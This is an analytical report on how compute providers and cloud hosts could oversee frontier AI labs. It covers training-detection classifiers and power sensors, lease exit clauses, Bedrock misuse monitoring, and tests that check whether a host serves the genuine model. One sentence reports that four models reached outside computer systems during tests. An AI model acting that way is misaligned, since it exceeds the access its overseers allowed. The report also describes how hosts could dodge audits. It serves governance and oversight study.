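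President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the first step in their plan is gone. Ansari thinks the order at least showed that this kind of reporting is workable. That seems a bit generous, because the order lasted only about 15 months and, as Ansari also says, nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company tried to cheat.

Part of the idea has come back as a measure against China. New Commerce Department rules on remote access to chips took effect on 19 November 2026, according to TecnoAndroid. Eastland describes them as a first step towards denying Chinese firms access to chip clusters that could train advanced models. Nvidia says it will apply the rules worldwide. Martin (2026) says in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that they will particularly affect Nvidia's partners in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. Cloud companies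 will therefore need to know more about some foreign customers, but the rules were not designed to reveal what American labs are training.

Ansari finds that Europe, Britain and the United States all lack an independent technical way to check the computing figures that companies report.

### Telling training from other work

To detect training, a provider would have to distinguish it from its customers' other computing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well software could do this using telemetry, the routine readings a chip produces about itself. They ran AI training, inference and other heavy computing, such as video rendering and scientific simulation, on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Once a second they recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, but they did not look at weights or training data.

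Over 1,404 runs, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It caught 98.9% of training runs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other runs as training. Accuracy falls, sometimes by a lot, when someone deliberately disguises the work. The machines also had at most eight GPUs each, whereas a frontier training run may use tens of thousands. Work on several GPUs was among the easiest to recognise, which is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the classifier would work at frontier scale.

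At these error rates, most alarms would be false if training workloads were rare. If a provider ran 10,000 workloads and 1% of them were training, the classifier would catch about 99 of the 100 training workloads. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303. About one in four of the roughly 402 alarms would be correct.

The share of alarms that are right depends heavily on how common training is. If half the workloads were training, about 97% of the alarms would be right. Training is probably much more common among customers who rent thousands of connected chips than among customers in general, so a provider could get far fewer false alarms by checking only the largest users. It could also set the classifier to flag fewer workloads, but the classifier would then miss more training.

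A provider serving a frontier lab would already expect to see training, so it would learn more from adding up the total computation than from the classifier's alarm that training was under way. The classifier would be most useful when a customer had said it was not training models.

### Measurements from outside the machine

Telemetry also has to pass through software before anyone can read it. This is manageable when a cloud company is watching a tenant, because the company controls the underlying system. But if the owner of the machines has something to hide, the readings come through the owner's own software. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their method would then need protection built into the hardware to stop the owner from blocking or faking the readings.

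In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, published in September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 GPU and measured the current. They trained a classifier on 930 five-second recordings covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. It distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. The GPU's owner can't edit what the sensor records, but an auditor has to enter the building to install it and would probably need someone on site continuously.

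*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) uses the same kind of sensor in a different way, to check whether a GPU is doing what its operator declared. The operator first declares what the GPU will do, such as answer requests or sit idle. The inspector records the current during that work, and a monitor raises an alarm if the current later differs from that recording. The monitor needs no examples of forbidden work. In the November study, it found all 188 episodes of hidden training that it was scored on, typically within about three seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

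Kimpson tested the method on one GPU with a very small model of 168 million parameters, so nobody knows yet how it would work in a commercial data centre. If each of 10,000 GPUs had its own monitor, and each monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They would have to check a sample of machines or find a way to combine the signals. The method also relies on accurate recordings of the permitted work. If those are wrong, the monitor can miss training without showing that anything is amiss.

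Scher and Thiergart, who had a hostile government in mind, expected this kind of classification to be difficult without access to the operator's code. They thought physical inspections could often make up for missing technology. The two sensor studies fit that view fairly well, since their methods rely on access to the operator's building instead of trust in its software.

Such access matters most when the compute provider and the lab are the same company. Heim and colleagues would count a company that trains on its own machines as a compute provider, so that it couldn't avoid the rules by calling the work internal. Google would then have to keep records of its Gemini training, but they would be self-reported, because Google would be both the customer and the record keeper.

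A regulator would then have no second set of logs to compare with Google's. The electricity company's records of the data centre's power use could still show that the machines were busy. But Ansari notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. To tell them apart without relying on the lab's word, a regulator would need an inspector or a trustworthy sensor inside the building.

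## Whether a supplier will act against its customer

A compute provider that notices something worrying can usually respond only by turning away business. The argument that one cautious firm could slow the whole industry depends on at least one supplier being willing to do this. Suppliers cut customers off in three well-publicised cases, but in two of them the supplier was reacting to a change of owner. For the largest suppliers, billions of dollars also depend on their customers' growth.

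### What a refusal costs

A supplier that refuses to serve a customer loses revenue, but how much depends on how quickly it can find another customer. While computing is scarce, that may not take long. SpaceX told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in June 2026 that it could "easily" redeploy the computers it rents to Anthropic, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Scarcity also makes a refusal more harmful to the customer, which has trouble finding a replacement. The research firm PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity, engineering work and slower service. Anthropic has since agreed to rent much more from SpaceX, so the cost would probably be higher now.

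A supplier that stops work without a contractual right can also expect a lawsuit. If it competes with the customer, the customer may add an antitrust complaint. Apart from export controls, American law puts little pressure on suppliers to refuse a customer.

Customers also remember how a supplier treats people who depend on it. In May xAI gave users less than two weeks' notice that it was retiring Grok 4.1 Fast and several other models. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, reports that one developer who had just moved to Grok 4.1 Fast vowed never to depend on xAI's products again. A cloud company that cut off a lab on weak evidence could frighten its other customers in the same way. But continuing to serve a customer can also damage a supplier's reputation if the public or the supplier's staff object to what the customer is doing.

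A supplier that competes with its customer has an extra reason to refuse to supply it, because the supplier may win the customer's users. Such a supplier is therefore more likely to act than a neutral one, but its claim to have acted for safety is harder to believe. SpaceX is in this position because it rents computers to Anthropic and owns xAI, which competes with Anthropic.

### The lease of Colossus 1

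On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The site has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and over 300 megawatts of capacity. Grok, a competitor of Anthropic's Claude, was trained there, but Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said its training had moved to the newer Colossus 2.

SpaceX had good commercial reasons to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Bloomberg reported that engineers had run into delays and mismatched chips when they tried to connect Colossus 1 to the company's other data centres (cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). Analysts say that Grok had too few users to use all of the site's capacity, and that SpaceX wanted a famous AI customer before selling shares to the public (quoted in Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*).

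Musk also gave a safety reason for accepting Anthropic as a customer. He wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and that he was impressed. He said SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies that took the right steps, but that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute" if their AI took "actions that harm humanity".

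It isn't clear that the contract contains this condition. Roytburg notes that the official announcement did not include it. When the SEC's staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements, the company replied that they were ordinary business contracts that it did not have to file. SpaceX has publicly described a different right, which lets either company leave on 90 days' notice. It told the SEC that using this right had no adverse contractual consequences.

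With that right, SpaceX wouldn't need to prove that Claude had harmed anyone. A separate harm clause would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act sooner, since 90 days is a long time to wait if a model is already causing harm.

### How long the lease runs

Press reports put the length of the lease at anywhere from six months to three years, partly because the companies described it differently and partly because they later changed it.

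| Date and source | Payment at full capacity | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May, SpaceX's first public prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice |
| Late May, Musk on X | Not mentioned | After a 180-day lease, with 90 days' notice |
| 12 June, SpaceX's final prospectus | $1.25 billion a month to May 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
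| 26 October, Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion a month, into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

A passage in the first prospectus, reproduced by Willison (2026), led to headlines such as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). Musk then said that SpaceX had asked for a short lease and might need the computers back. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* interpreted this as 180 fixed days followed by a right to cancel with 90 days' notice. The final prospectus suggests instead that three fixed months and 90 days' notice together make up the roughly 180 days, an explanation that IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* also gives. Musk and SpaceX's lawyers were therefore probably describing the same contract.

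By June the arrangement had grown to cover about 325,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. By October Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion, and it would pay the full amount only if neither side ended the agreement early.

The agreements were still in force when Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and neither side could give notice before January. The agreements could end between April and the end of June 2027, depending on the exact day each fixed period ends. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, the deal would not continue past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026), which found no report of a cancellation notice.

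### An outside check, or a rival's hold

On a favourable reading, an outsider can now stop part of Anthropic's work. Musk at least asked about safety before he rented out the computers, and a lab that fears losing its machines has a reason to be careful. SpaceX also has considerable power over Anthropic, which tells investors that failing to secure enough computing would seriously threaten its ability to train and offer its models.

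But Musk, who holds this power, runs a competitor and has published no definition of harm. Willison presumes that Musk would decide for himself what counts as harm, and calls the arrangement a new kind of supply-chain risk for Anthropic. In February Musk had called Claude "misanthropic and evil" because he thought it was biased against white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. He might therefore decide that an AI harms humanity because he dislikes its answers about race or sex.

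Musk has also said that SpaceX might want the machines back if computing became "super tight". Since the 90-day exit apparently requires no justification, SpaceX could end the deal to get the machines back and say it was worried about safety. Gene Munster, an investor quoted by Roytburg, gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years. He thought the main risk was that Musk might change his mind, and was less concerned about the contract's terms.

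For now, SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a customer. An unnamed "Customer B" accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5 billion, and Bloomberg identified that customer as Anthropic. SpaceX's claim that it could easily replace the customer deserves some scepticism, because the company was trying to persuade the SEC that it did not depend on the contract.

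SpaceX is not known to have threatened to use the harm condition since May. Anthropic disclosed in October that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during tests, but Musk may not count that as harming humanity. The arrangement currently gives SpaceX mostly commercial leverage over Anthropic. To work as a safety check, it would need a published standard, someone other than a competitor to apply it, and a way to act within days.

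### Three customers that lost access

Suppliers have cut customers off before. The following cases became public because the customer, the supplier or the press talked about them.

| Customer and supplier | Reason given | Who supplied the information | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, by Anthropic, June 2025 | OpenAI was expected to buy Windsurf; Anthropic was short of computing | News reports about the sale | Less than five days' notice |
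| Israeli military unit, by Microsoft, September 2025 | Microsoft forbids mass surveillance of civilians | Journalists, then Microsoft's own business records | 50 days after the main news report |
| Cursor, by OpenAI, August 2026 | SpaceX had bought Cursor | The purchase was public | 76 days' notice proposed |

Windsurf makes a programming tool that uses other companies' models. When OpenAI was planning to buy Windsurf, its chief executive complained that Anthropic had withdrawn nearly all its direct capacity for several Claude models. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic wanted to save scarce computing for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Cognition bought Windsurf in July, and the tool regained full access to Claude. Its quick return suggests that Anthropic had objected to the buyer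 and did not consider the tool dangerous.

In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, published on 28 August, OpenAI likewise presented its decision as a response to a new owner and proposed ending access on 12 November. A lab may have good reason to stop a competitor from studying its model through a customer's account, but doing so mainly protects the lab's business.

Microsoft's case concerned harm from surveillance rather than from a dangerous model. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft had said in May that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people. After the Guardian's report it opened a second review, and on 25 September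 its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services.

Smith said that Microsoft had examined its own business records and had not read the customer's data. Those records supported parts of the Guardian's account, but Microsoft searched for the relevant evidence only after journalists' reporting prompted it to. The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved the data soon after the first article and planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud. If the unit did so, Microsoft's refusal interrupted the surveillance but did not end it.

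None of the three cut-offs was about a model that was itself dangerous, and only Microsoft's was about harmful use. Three cases can't show how often suppliers refuse customers for safety reasons, because quiet closures of suspicious accounts rarely make the news. They show that a supplier can act within days if it wants to, but none involved a compute provider shutting down a leading lab's training, which would cost both sides far more.

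### Suppliers with money in the lab

Several of Anthropic's suppliers own shares in it, but this gives them little formal control. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, that its non-voting shares belong mainly to strategic business partners. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a separate trust chooses most of the board.

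The suppliers gain or lose with their customer's share price. If Google owns about 13% of Anthropic, as Chinese press reports expected, its stake was worth about $125 billion at the $965 billion valuation given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). A refusal that reduced Anthropic's value by a fifth would cost Google about $25 billion, on top of any lost sales. Google would also lose money if a disaster ruined Anthropic, so it has some reason to press for safety. But it would lose money from a refusal immediately, and the disaster might never happen.

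Anthropic receives some other financing only as it takes on more hardware. Amazon has given it a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing, as capefearadvisors found in its quarterly report. Google and AMD have also linked some of their funding to Anthropic's lease payments or the installation of their equipment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*.

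Broadcom has promised to cover part of the loss if Anthropic stops paying for equipment in a $63 billion leasing deal. It would pay the difference between 72.5% of the outstanding amount and the price the equipment fetched. If Anthropic still owed $40 billion and the equipment sold for $20 billion, for example, Broadcom would pay $9 billion:

0.725 × $40 billion − $20 billion = $9 billion

Broadcom's maximum liability could reach about $43 billion. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA warned that the Google-designed chips would be harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's. Broadcom would therefore take a considerable risk by withholding something Anthropic needed to stay in business.

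### Computing that Anthropic pays for anyway

Besides the $110 billion it promised Amazon, Anthropic has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay all three whether or not it uses the computers. Infobae, citing Data Center Dynamics, says these contracts are mostly non-cancellable except after a serious breach that goes uncorrected.

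These contracts discourage a supplier from imposing a pause on its customer. If Anthropic pauses its own work, the cloud company still gets paid, but if the cloud company switches off the machines, it may lose the payments and face a claim for damages.

Anthropic bears more of the cost. Its commitments to buy or lease, mostly for computing, total $900.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), though some contracts allow an early exit. Reuters found that about 80% of a smaller total in an earlier draft was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*.

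Anthropic has committed to spending billions on computing, but many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company telling investors that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet these commitments. Downing estimates that the five largest computing deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once all the capacity arrives. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year.

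How much a pause would cost Anthropic depends on what it stops. If it postpones a training run, it can use those computers to serve customers, because it manages its computing as one pool and has had more demand than it could meet. The pause would then mainly delay a new model. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* reports that Anthropic has already delayed one training run for more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and that it warns investors such pauses can postpone revenue and let competitors get ahead.

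Withdrawing Claude from sale would cost much more. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, so a month without sales would lose Anthropic about $5.6 billion. Meanwhile, EconoTimes reports that $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, an average of about $5.9 billion a month. Some customers might also switch to another lab permanently.

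Anthropic could still afford to pause for a few months, but a slowdown lasting several years would be much harder to pay for. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. With no revenue and no other expenses, that would cover about two years of payments at $5.9 billion a month. But Anthropic expects $451.6 billion of its commitments to fall due before the end of 2030, which works out at nearly $10 billion a month or more after the first year.

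Some of the financing would also become more expensive if revenue grew too slowly. Anthropic can cover certain lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. UA.News reports that the interest rate rises from 9% to 13% if Anthropic misses revenue conditions, which adds $400 million a year in interest for every $10 billion borrowed. Broadcom could then also convert the notes into shares at 85% of the market price, which would reduce the other shareholders' stakes in the company.

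If all the leading labs agreed to slow down, each would be less likely to lose customers to the others but would still owe its suppliers fixed payments. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic won't adopt a general slowdown unless the rest of the industry does too. The fixed payments help explain that position, although Anthropic would probably hold it without them because it fears falling behind.

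The SpaceX agreements are more flexible than the big cloud contracts. Once the fixed periods end, Anthropic could drop about $3.1 billion a month of spending with 90 days' notice. That would make it cheaper for Anthropic to slow down, though the same clause also lets SpaceX, a rival, take back the computers Anthropic uses.

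## What changes when another firm serves the model

A company that only rents out computers can do little about a dangerous model except switch off the machines. A cloud company that serves the model to its own customers can do more, because it handles their requests, can look for misuse and holds a copy of the weights. Some of the lab's oversight therefore passes to this outside host. If the lab publishes the weights, anyone who downloads them can host the model.

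### Three ways to serve a model

A lab that serves its own model does most of the monitoring itself, even on rented machines, and can act on what it finds without another firm's agreement.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to other companies' models through a service called Amazon Bedrock. The lab that made a model delivers it to AWS, which copies the software into accounts that Amazon staff run. AWS says the lab can't enter those accounts, so it can't see the logs or what customers type.

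If a lab publishes a model's weights, the firm hosting the model may have no contract with the lab. For example, NVIDIA uses its own trial terms to offer access to Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI. NVIDIA tells users that it neither owns nor developed the model.

The middle column of the table describes Claude Fable 5 and its successors on Bedrock in November 2026. Other models and clouds may have different terms.

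| Question | The lab serves its own model | A cloud company serves it under licence | Anyone serves published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the prompts? | The lab | AWS, but not Anthropic | Whoever runs the copy |
| Who watches for misuse? | The lab | AWS, because Anthropic requires it | Each host, if it chooses to |
| Who can change the safeguards? | The lab | Anthropic, through a new version or new terms; AWS, through its own filters | Anyone with a copy |
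| Who can withdraw the model? | The lab | AWS, on its own decision or at Anthropic's request | Each host, but only its own copy |
| Who could copy the weights? | Lab staff with access, and perhaps the data centre's | The same people, plus AWS staff with access | Everyone |

### Who reads the prompts on Amazon's service

Amazon and Anthropic changed how they divide the work of monitoring for misuse at least twice in 2026. At the beginning of June, AWS still promised in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* that no person would read customers' prompts or the model's answers. Software sorted them by type of harm, and AWS could share the resulting statistics with Anthropic, but not the text.

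Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 arrived later that month with stricter terms. To use either model on Bedrock, customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's answers to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people read them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS made clear in its launch post that Anthropic had asked for this. Many banks and European companies had chosen Bedrock because labs never saw their data. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that without this guarantee Bedrock was merely Anthropic's own service "with fewer features".

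By November, AWS was doing the reviewing itself. Under the rules in its *Data retention*, AWS keeps all prompts and answers for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 for up to 30 days. Its staff may read them, but it sends nothing to Anthropic. Customers who don't accept these terms get an error message. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 don't have this requirement.

The edition of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* for Amazon's European cloud has narrower rules. Software checks all stored Fable traffic, but people may read only what the software has flagged. For most OpenAI models, AWS stores only the flagged traffic. If AWS finds a likely violation, it can email the customer to ask for an explanation, and it can suspend customers who break the terms or don't reply.

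Anthropic still requires someone to monitor these models. It classes Fable 5.1 as a "Covered Model", and its extra rules on storage, safety review and access apply wherever the model is sold, according to AWS (2026). But Anthropic no longer sees the evidence of misuse when another firm serves the model. AWS probably knows more about who its customers are, while Anthropic knows more about how people misuse Claude. If a criminal spread an attack across Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, each company would have only part of the evidence, which might not look alarming by itself.

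Customers who qualify for a scheme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are exempt from most of this for now, and have nothing stored until the end of 2026. After that, AWS plans to let them hold the stored text under their own encryption keys while software continues to check it. The exemption makes sense for a hospital with confidential records, but it depends on who the customer is, so someone who misuses a trusted company's account would face fewer checks than an ordinary customer.

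Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud described a similar division in 2025. Microsoft's staff could review prompts its filters had flagged, but OpenAI did not receive them.

### Is the served model the one the lab tested?

A lab's safety tests cover the version the lab tested, and a host may serve a slightly different one. Many hosts save money by quantizing the model, which means storing each weight less precisely. A host may also fine-tune the model, hide a watermark in its answers or set it up incorrectly.

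Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that a customer can run without the host's help. The customer sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the original model and collects several answers from each. The test then compares the answers in pairs and counts the positions at which they match. If the host is running the original model, its answers should match the original's as often as the original's answers match each other:

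distance = match within the original's answers + match within the host's answers − 2 × match between the two

Suppose two answers from the original model agree at 20 positions on average, two from the host's model agree at 30, and an answer from the original and one from the host agree at 18. The distance is 20 + 30 − 2 × 18 = 14, whereas for identical models it would be about zero. To check whether 14 could be due to chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and count how often the distance is at least that large.

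In simulations with ten answers per prompt, the test typically caught an altered model about 77% of the time. Gao and colleagues then tried it on 31 versions of Meta's Llama models sold by nine hosts in the summer of 2024, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Those 11 were all four of Perplexity's versions, three of Amazon's four, two of Groq's four, one of Fireworks' four and one of Replicate's two. The test flagged none of the 13 at Azure, Deepinfra, Together and Anyscale.

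Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's version of the smallest Llama 3 model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, was. Only two of the nine hosts had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. (Liang co-founded Together, which passed every test. The paper discloses this and says that no host knew about the work before publication.)

The test measures only whether the answers differ, so a flagged model isn't necessarily worse or more dangerous. For safety, the test's ability to detect fine-tuning matters most, because even a little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards. The test had a better than even chance of detecting a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

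### Hosts that try to hide a change

A dishonest host could recognise an audit by its unusual prompts and send those prompts to the genuine model. It could also mix answers from several models to make the substitution harder to detect. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test meant to withstand such tricks, but like Gao and colleagues' check of Llama, it needs published weights for comparison. A customer of a closed model such as Claude has to rely on the lab's own service for that comparison.

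Text-based tests can wrongly flag honest hosts for swapping the model, because many hosts add their own system prompt, which changes the wording of the answers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, instead test which tools a model chooses to call, such as a search engine or a calendar. Their test detected all 630 substitutions they tried and wrongly flagged 7% of unaltered models that had an added system prompt. This method also suits AI agents, because when a model calls a tool, many services discard the text and return only the call.

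A model's ordinary text output may reveal little about who is serving it. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reanalysed the answers Gao and colleagues had collected, using a classifier to predict which of nine hosts had produced each one. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the classifier identified the right host 13% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing.

Customers have more reason to suspect unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow APIs", services that claim to resell access to well-known models, and ran Gao and colleagues' test on three of them. At one reseller, the models sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave statistically different answers from OpenAI's own versions on mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test wouldn't prove a reseller honest, since the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

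A host willing to cooperate could instead prove that it had run the right model. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes checking only a small share of requests this way, which keeps costs down. It argues that a host gains from cheating only if it cheats often. If a host substituted a cheaper model on 5% of requests and an auditor could perfectly verify 100 random ones, the auditor would catch at least one substitution 99.4% of the time:

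1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

That reasoning works well for fraud but less well for safety. A host that removed the safeguards for one valued customer might alter only one request in 10,000. The same audit would have about a 1% chance of detecting the change, and the altered requests could be the most dangerous ones.

### A lab that checks its hosts

Moonshot AI tests other companies' copies of its models because it found that many of them didn't work properly. After users complained about strange scores, it compared its own service with outside hosts and found "widespread" differences, according to Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. Many of the complaints were caused by hosts or users choosing the wrong settings. Moonshot could enforce the right settings on its own service but only recommend them elsewhere.

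Moonshot now offers six tests for problems such as ignored settings, badly processed images, and faults that appear only in long answers. One test sends Moonshot's prompts to a host and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service, according to EvalScope, a testing toolkit. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot plans to publish every host's results, and it gives hosts early access to new models so that they can find errors before customers do.

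A host can fail these tests without acting in bad faith. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and at first got results far from those of Moonshot's own service, which had made 1,286 tool calls without a formatting error. An independent tester would be more convincing than Moonshot, which competes with the hosts it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* promotes the company's own service alongside the results.

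Moonshot's tests also measure quality, not safety. A host could fine-tune the model to answer questions about weapons and still pass all six, provided the model still solved mathematics problems and called the right tools. *Real Money, Fake Models* comes closer to testing safety, since two of its four question sets contain harmful requests. A lab that licenses its model to a host could require the host to pass the lab's own safety tests regularly, with prompts the host had not seen.

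### When several small changes add up

Even if a host runs the right weights, the finished product may behave in ways nobody tested. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for the way components from different firms influence one another. They sort the changes a component can make into five kinds: adding information or abilities, altering how the model behaves, adapting it to one user, restricting it, and changing how it presents an answer.

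One example is a company's mental-health chatbot. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside AI service then classifies the case as a crisis. A server attaches a crisis plan, and an open-weight model writes a reply based on the plan. The employee, who may only have had a bad afternoon, ends up with a formal report on file. Testing the database, the classifier and the model separately might have found nothing wrong.

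Neumann and Singh argue that the two usual kinds of audit would work poorly in such a case. Tests of the model alone leave out everything the other firms add. Tests of the finished application may reveal a failure but often can't show its cause, because each firm can see only the nearby parts of the chain. Neumann and Singh want auditors to follow data from one component to the next and measure how much each contributes to the final result. They acknowledge a drawback to this approach, since publishing a product's safety instructions would help people who want to get round them.

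Testing every combination of model version, host and application prompt would be impractical. Four versions, five hosts and 20 prompts would already make 400 combinations, and an update to any part would create more. Neumann and Singh don't measure how often combinations cause harm, so it isn't clear how much testing is worth paying for. For many purposes, an application company could test its own finished product thoroughly and retest it whenever a supplier changed something, though the host would have to announce its changes.

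Hopkins and colleagues did measure two such effects, although in much simpler systems. In the first, a company has to explain why its hiring tool rejected someone, but the tool relies on other firms' models. The company can't examine those models cheaply, so it combines its suppliers' explanations with its own. Each explanation is slightly wrong, and the errors multiply. For a chain of *d* models, the expected error in the final explanation is at most

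*a*ᵈ⁻¹ × *E* + *b* × (1 + *a* + … + *a*ᵈ⁻²)

where *E* is the error in the first supplier's explanation, and *a* and *b* depend on the models and on how carefully each firm works. If *a* is 2 and both *b* and *E* are 1, the limit is 3 for a chain of two models and 15 for a chain of four. If *a* were below 1, the error would level off instead, so long chains are a serious problem only when each step enlarges the errors it receives.

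Simulations with small neural networks and invented data gave the same result. As chains grew longer or drew on more suppliers, the combined explanations differed more from explanations made with access to the whole system. They were also less useful as advice, because a rejected applicant who followed them would have to change more to get a different decision.

The second experiment more closely resembles an application company adapting a lab's model. Hopkins and colleagues trained image classifiers to tell water birds from land birds without relying on the background. This task was a simple stand-in for fairness between groups of people. They then fine-tuned these classifiers under various fairness rules, training more than 10,000 models in total.

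The fine-tuned models didn't necessarily keep the fairness that the first developer built in. But the stricter the first developer's rule was, the more accuracy the second developer had to give up to reach a given level of fairness. The first developer's choice also affected the result more than the second's. If the same holds for safety, a lab can't count on its safeguards surviving fine-tuning, but its decisions will still affect what an application company can do with the model. This is a large extrapolation, because the experiment used pictures of birds, changed only each classifier's last layer and involved one round of adaptation. It doesn't show what happens when a third or fourth firm alters a language model.

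### What partners told each other

Joint oversight also depends on companies telling each other what they are doing. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to review new models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India without waiting for the board's approval.

The New York Times reported on these tests in June 2024, based on an account from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had involved any OpenAI model, but later acknowledged that some Bing results had come from an early version of what became GPT-4 and that the board had approved the tests only afterwards. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that one of OpenAI's directors had learned of the tests from an employee in a hallway, after a long board meeting where nobody had mentioned them.

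The safety board could review a release but apparently could not prevent one, because Microsoft already had the model. If OpenAI had handed over the weights only after the review, Microsoft would have had to wait. The case also suggests that two companies may not automatically check each other. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computing, which gave it a reason not to object to a small test.

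Anthropic had even less visibility into how Claude was used through Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US military. In November 2024 the two companies and AWS announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies. In February 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

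Anthropic said it couldn't comment on whether Claude was used in any particular operation, and that all customers had to follow its usage policies. Axios quoted a US official as saying that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was used in the raid. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with its partners, apart from routine technical matters, so what it knew and when is still disputed.

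Anthropic had to ask another company how the military was using its model if the official was right, and may not have asked at all if its own account was right. Either way, a usage policy is weak when the lab can't see how its model is used, because the lab relies on customers or deployers to report their own violations. Owning the whole chain might not have helped much here, because military secrecy would restrict what most of Anthropic's staff could see even if it had served the agencies directly, although a few employees with security clearance could have checked.

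### Withdrawing a model

In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, citing national security and cybersecurity. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone.

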